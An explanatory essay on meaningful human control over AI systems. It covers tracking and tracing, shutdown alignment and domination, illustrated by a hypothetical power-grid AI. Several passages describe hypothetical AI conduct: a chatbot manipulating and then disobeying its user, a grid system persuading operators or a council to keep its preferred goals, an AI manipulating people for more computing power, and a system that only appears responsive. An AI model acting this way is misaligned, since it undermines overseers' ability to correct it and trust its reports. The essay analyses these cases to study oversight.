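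A grid system could make the same kind of mistake if it kept the hospital supplied all year only because the hospital shares a line with a factory that pays for priority. To find out whether the system tracks the patients' needs, the engineers must ask what it would do if the factory closed.

The definition requires the relevant reasons to be human but does not specify whose, so they may belong to operators, designers or lawmakers. A self-driving car, for instance, should follow society's traffic rules rather than one driver's interpretation of them. The reasons may also be bad. If a commander who knows that a weapon cannot obey the laws of war uses it for an unlawful attack, the weapon tracks the commander's reasons and the attack is under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard control as necessary but not sufficient for a good system.

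### Tracing

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

This understanding can come before the system acts. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely by the time they crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink when they knew they would drive. Similarly, a pilot can inspect an aircraft's automatic systems before take-off, relying partly on the engineers who built them.

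Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No single person has both the necessary knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so the weapon is not under meaningful human control.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the condition to all intelligent systems. If nobody has the required understanding of a system, it is outside meaningful human control, however well it responds to reasons. On their account, the grid system that serves the district in ways nobody can confirm or understand therefore fails both conditions.

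### How a capability gap affects the two conditions

A more capable system could track human reasons better, if we set aside the need for proof. An early switching program might respond only to the load on each line, while its successor also recognises that a long outage would endanger a dialysis patient. According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022), control on this account depends less on a causal link between person and machine than on how far the machine's behaviour varies with the person's reasons. That relationship is no weaker when an operator is too slow to refuse an order.

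The same improvements make tracing harder, because fewer people can understand what the system can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general should consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes whether the weapon can obey the law in that place, whether staff could deactivate it immediately and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders could assess all this in practice, even for weapons with no better judgement than a general's.

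A grid manager could try to satisfy the tracing condition by accepting responsibility for whatever the system does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin. But that person controls only the decision to toss it, not how it lands, and a manager who cannot predict the system is in much the same position.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, turn the two conditions into four properties that designers can work towards:

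- The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", which defines where it ought to operate as well as where it can, and the AI stays within it.
- People and the AI have compatible representations of the task, their surroundings and each other's abilities.
- The relevant people have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
- Explicit links connect the AI's actions to decisions by people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

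Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient, and treat each as a matter of degree. Their summary of tracking leaves out "demonstrably and verifiably", but their fourth property makes tracing easier to check, since people should be able to identify the human decisions that led to any consequence of the system's actions. They acknowledge that this may require more than the original account did.

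The third property causes a problem when the AI is much more capable than its overseers. In the scheme that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt, a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. An operator who can't judge a switching plan should therefore have neither authority over it nor responsibility for it. The AI has the ability, so it could take the authority, but the scheme reserves responsibility for humans. Managers or designers could accept the responsibility, but they would face the same limit unless they understood the plan better than the operator does.

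### A system that stops when it should, whatever people say

Carey and Everitt, whose conditions for a reliable shutdown button include obedience to the human, also define a property that leaves obedience out. A system has shutdown alignment if it is certain to stop whenever, on the information available to the human, continuing has a lower expected value than stopping:

E[*U* | information] < E[*U* if shut down | information] ⇒ P(*S* = 0 | information) = 1

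The definition does not include the human's request, *H*. If stopping is also safe on average, the human's expected outcome is at least zero, the same guarantee that an obedient system gives a vigilant human.

Their example is a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. Whenever the chatbot ought to stop, the manipulated user asks it to continue, and it disobeys by stopping. The outcome is good because the chatbot has worked out what the user really values. A grid system could likewise persuade its operators to leave it running during a dangerous fault and then shut itself down anyway. This would keep the district safe without any contribution from the operators.

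Carey and Everitt separate good outcomes from control by asking what would happen if the human changed their mind. Suppose the chatbot's user now cares only about being obeyed. If the chatbot keeps manipulating and disobeying them, the user gets −1, compared with 0 for shutting it down. A different aligned system might notice the change and adapt, but the definition of alignment doesn't guarantee this. A chatbot that leaves the user's judgement alone and follows instructions passes the test.

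Alignment and obedience can coincide. Carey and Everitt prove that they do for a cautious, shutdown-aligned system that controls its own shutdown, is sufficiently uncertain about what people value and doesn't simply shut down every time. Such a system must keep the human vigilant and obey the requests it receives, because it needs those requests to find out when to stop. But as in the off-switch games, this reason weakens as the system learns what people value.

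Even the stricter combination of obedience, vigilance and caution permits some manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an AI that cures cancer but also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human might let it continue, because the overall result is still worth having.

### Extending a person's will

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that an "off-the-loop" weapon, which nobody can guide or override after launch, remains under human control if it extends the will of the people who deploy it. Wood points out that requiring human control over every attack would rule out anti-missile systems that armed forces have used for decades.

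Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that identifies targets by radar, sound and vibration, and cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer. The soldiers deploying it can keep it away from building sites, launch it at night when farm vehicles are unlikely to be out, and programme it to switch off after an hour. They decide the policy the weapon follows, but not each shot. If it still hits a bulldozer, they have taken a risk with a weapon they control, as a soldier does when throwing a grenade into a building.

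This argument depends on the soldiers understanding the weapon well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do. Wood also excludes weapons that learn in the field. Wood calls it "will-offloading" when people instead defer to a system because they think it judges better than they do. This can happen even if they make every final decision, as when an officer approves whatever targets a program recommends.

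Under Wood's distinction, a council is offloading if it asks the grid system for the best way to restore power after a storm and cannot foresee what the system will do. The council could avoid this by restricting the system to plans whose effects its engineers can predict, but the system would then be less useful.

Wood objects to tracking as a condition of control. A thermostat keeps an office at the temperature its owner chose, but it can't respond when a visiting colleague needs a warmer room for medical reasons. The owner still controls the thermostat and has just forgotten to adjust it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that a thermostat needs to track only the reasons relevant to its job. In any case, the owner has control because they can predict what the thermostat will do, and the council can't predict what its storm plan will do.

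People in Wood's cases can easily change their minds, though they may have to wait. Wood counts the thermostat as controlled even if the owner can adjust it only in the early morning. The soldiers can change the weapon's settings before its next launch, and they understand it well enough to know what the change will do. Waiting is tolerable when a weapon switches off after an hour, but much less so when a grid system runs for years.

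### Getting what people want

Chin and colleagues define control without requiring anyone to control the AI. Under their definition, people are in control if they can choose realistic goals that would not happen anyway and reliably achieve them. A farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry, so power over the crops is not enough. On this view, people who want a warm home have control if they can reliably get one, whether or not they could run a power station.

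People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. This could happen if courts received so much AI-generated fake evidence that they could no longer reach reliable verdicts. Whether a system is under control also depends on whose goals are considered. A power company that reliably minimises total hours without power has control in this sense, but a village that loses its supply every winter does not.

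The definition includes the ability to set new goals, so people who could never change their minds would not fully meet it. People also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. After telling the grid system to protect the village, the council has to find out whether the village still loses power. Chin and colleagues warn that AI can distort what people perceive, for example by selecting what they see online. A council that relied on the grid system's own reports might think it had control when it didn't.

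Chin and colleagues exclude foregone conclusions so that humanity doesn't count as controlling the sunrise. The exclusion also applies to outcomes that a benevolent system would bring about regardless of what people asked. If the grid system would protect the village whatever the council asked, the village's supply is a foregone conclusion for the council too. The council controls that outcome only if its choice makes a difference. Where the AI system is the only means of supplying the village, the council therefore needs some influence over the system after all.

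### Depending on goodwill

Aguirre argues that alignment is not control. In his analogy of a slow chief executive, the employees share her aims, but she still doesn't run the company. One of his five properties of meaningful control is the ability to modify a system's goals, and people can lack that ability even if the system's present goals are exactly what they want.

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to care about this difference even when the outcomes are good. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the slave depends on the master's kindness and can do nothing if it ends. Pettit calls this domination and defines freedom as its absence.

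Pettit also uses the word "track" when he argues that power is arbitrary unless something forces it to track the interests and opinions of the people it affects. Elections, courts and the right to contest decisions are meant to force governments to do this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track people's reasons. By Pettit's standard, people also need some way to make it do so.

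Suppose two grid systems supply the village equally reliably. The first does so because it has concluded that the villagers matter. The second does so because the council set that goal, can check the result and can return the breakers to local control. If the council later decides that another village needs more protection, it can require the second system to provide it, but can only hope that the first agrees.

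Critics of Pettit, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, argue that a person's freedom depends on how probable interference is, so a master who will almost certainly never interfere reduces it very little. By the same reasoning, a system with an extremely reliable disposition to serve people might protect the village better than a council, which can be careless or unjust. This objection is serious if people know how reliable the disposition is, but they may have no way of estimating that if the system is much more capable than they are.

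Another difficulty is that domination usually means subjection to someone's will, and Wood denies that machines have one. If Wood is right, the villagers may be subject to whoever sets the system's goals. If nobody can set those goals, the villagers' position is more like depending on the weather, which they don't control even though it dominates no one.

### Would people know that the new goal had failed?

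A change of mind is also a good practical test of tracking, because tracking concerns what the system would do if people's reasons were different. Suppose that after the village's bad winter, the council rules that no district may go without power for more than four hours at a time. If the system ignores the new rule, the villagers will know the reset has failed the first time an outage lasts five hours, even if they don't understand the system.

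Other goals are much harder to check. Suppose the council decides to accept more short outages to reduce the yearly chance of a total collapse from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. If the system follows the new goal, the chance of ten years without a collapse is about 99 per cent. If it allows more short outages but leaves the risk of collapse unchanged, the chance is still about 90 per cent. The council would therefore learn almost nothing from ten years without a collapse. At the old risk, it would have to wait about 300 years for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

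The engineers could check whether the system now holds more capacity in reserve. But if only the system understands how a collapse would start, they can't tell whether it has reserved the right capacity.

The system might also persuade the council to return to the old goal. Its behaviour would then match the council's reasons again, but only because the system had changed those reasons to fit its behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can exclude this case because their test depends on what the system would do if the council kept its new reasons, and because under the theory they adapt, reasons produced by manipulation are not a person's own. But someone still has to tell whether good evidence or manipulation changed the council's mind.

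Whether tracking can serve as a criterion of control therefore depends on the words "demonstrably and verifiably". They make it a verification criterion, which people can rely on only as far as they can check the system's responses. If those words are dropped, tracking requires only that the system serve people well. Designers have good reason to aim for that, especially where no check is possible, but a system could serve people well even if none of their choices made any difference to it.

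A regulator that accepted tracking without evidence would have to accept the same claim about a system that had only learnt to appear responsive.
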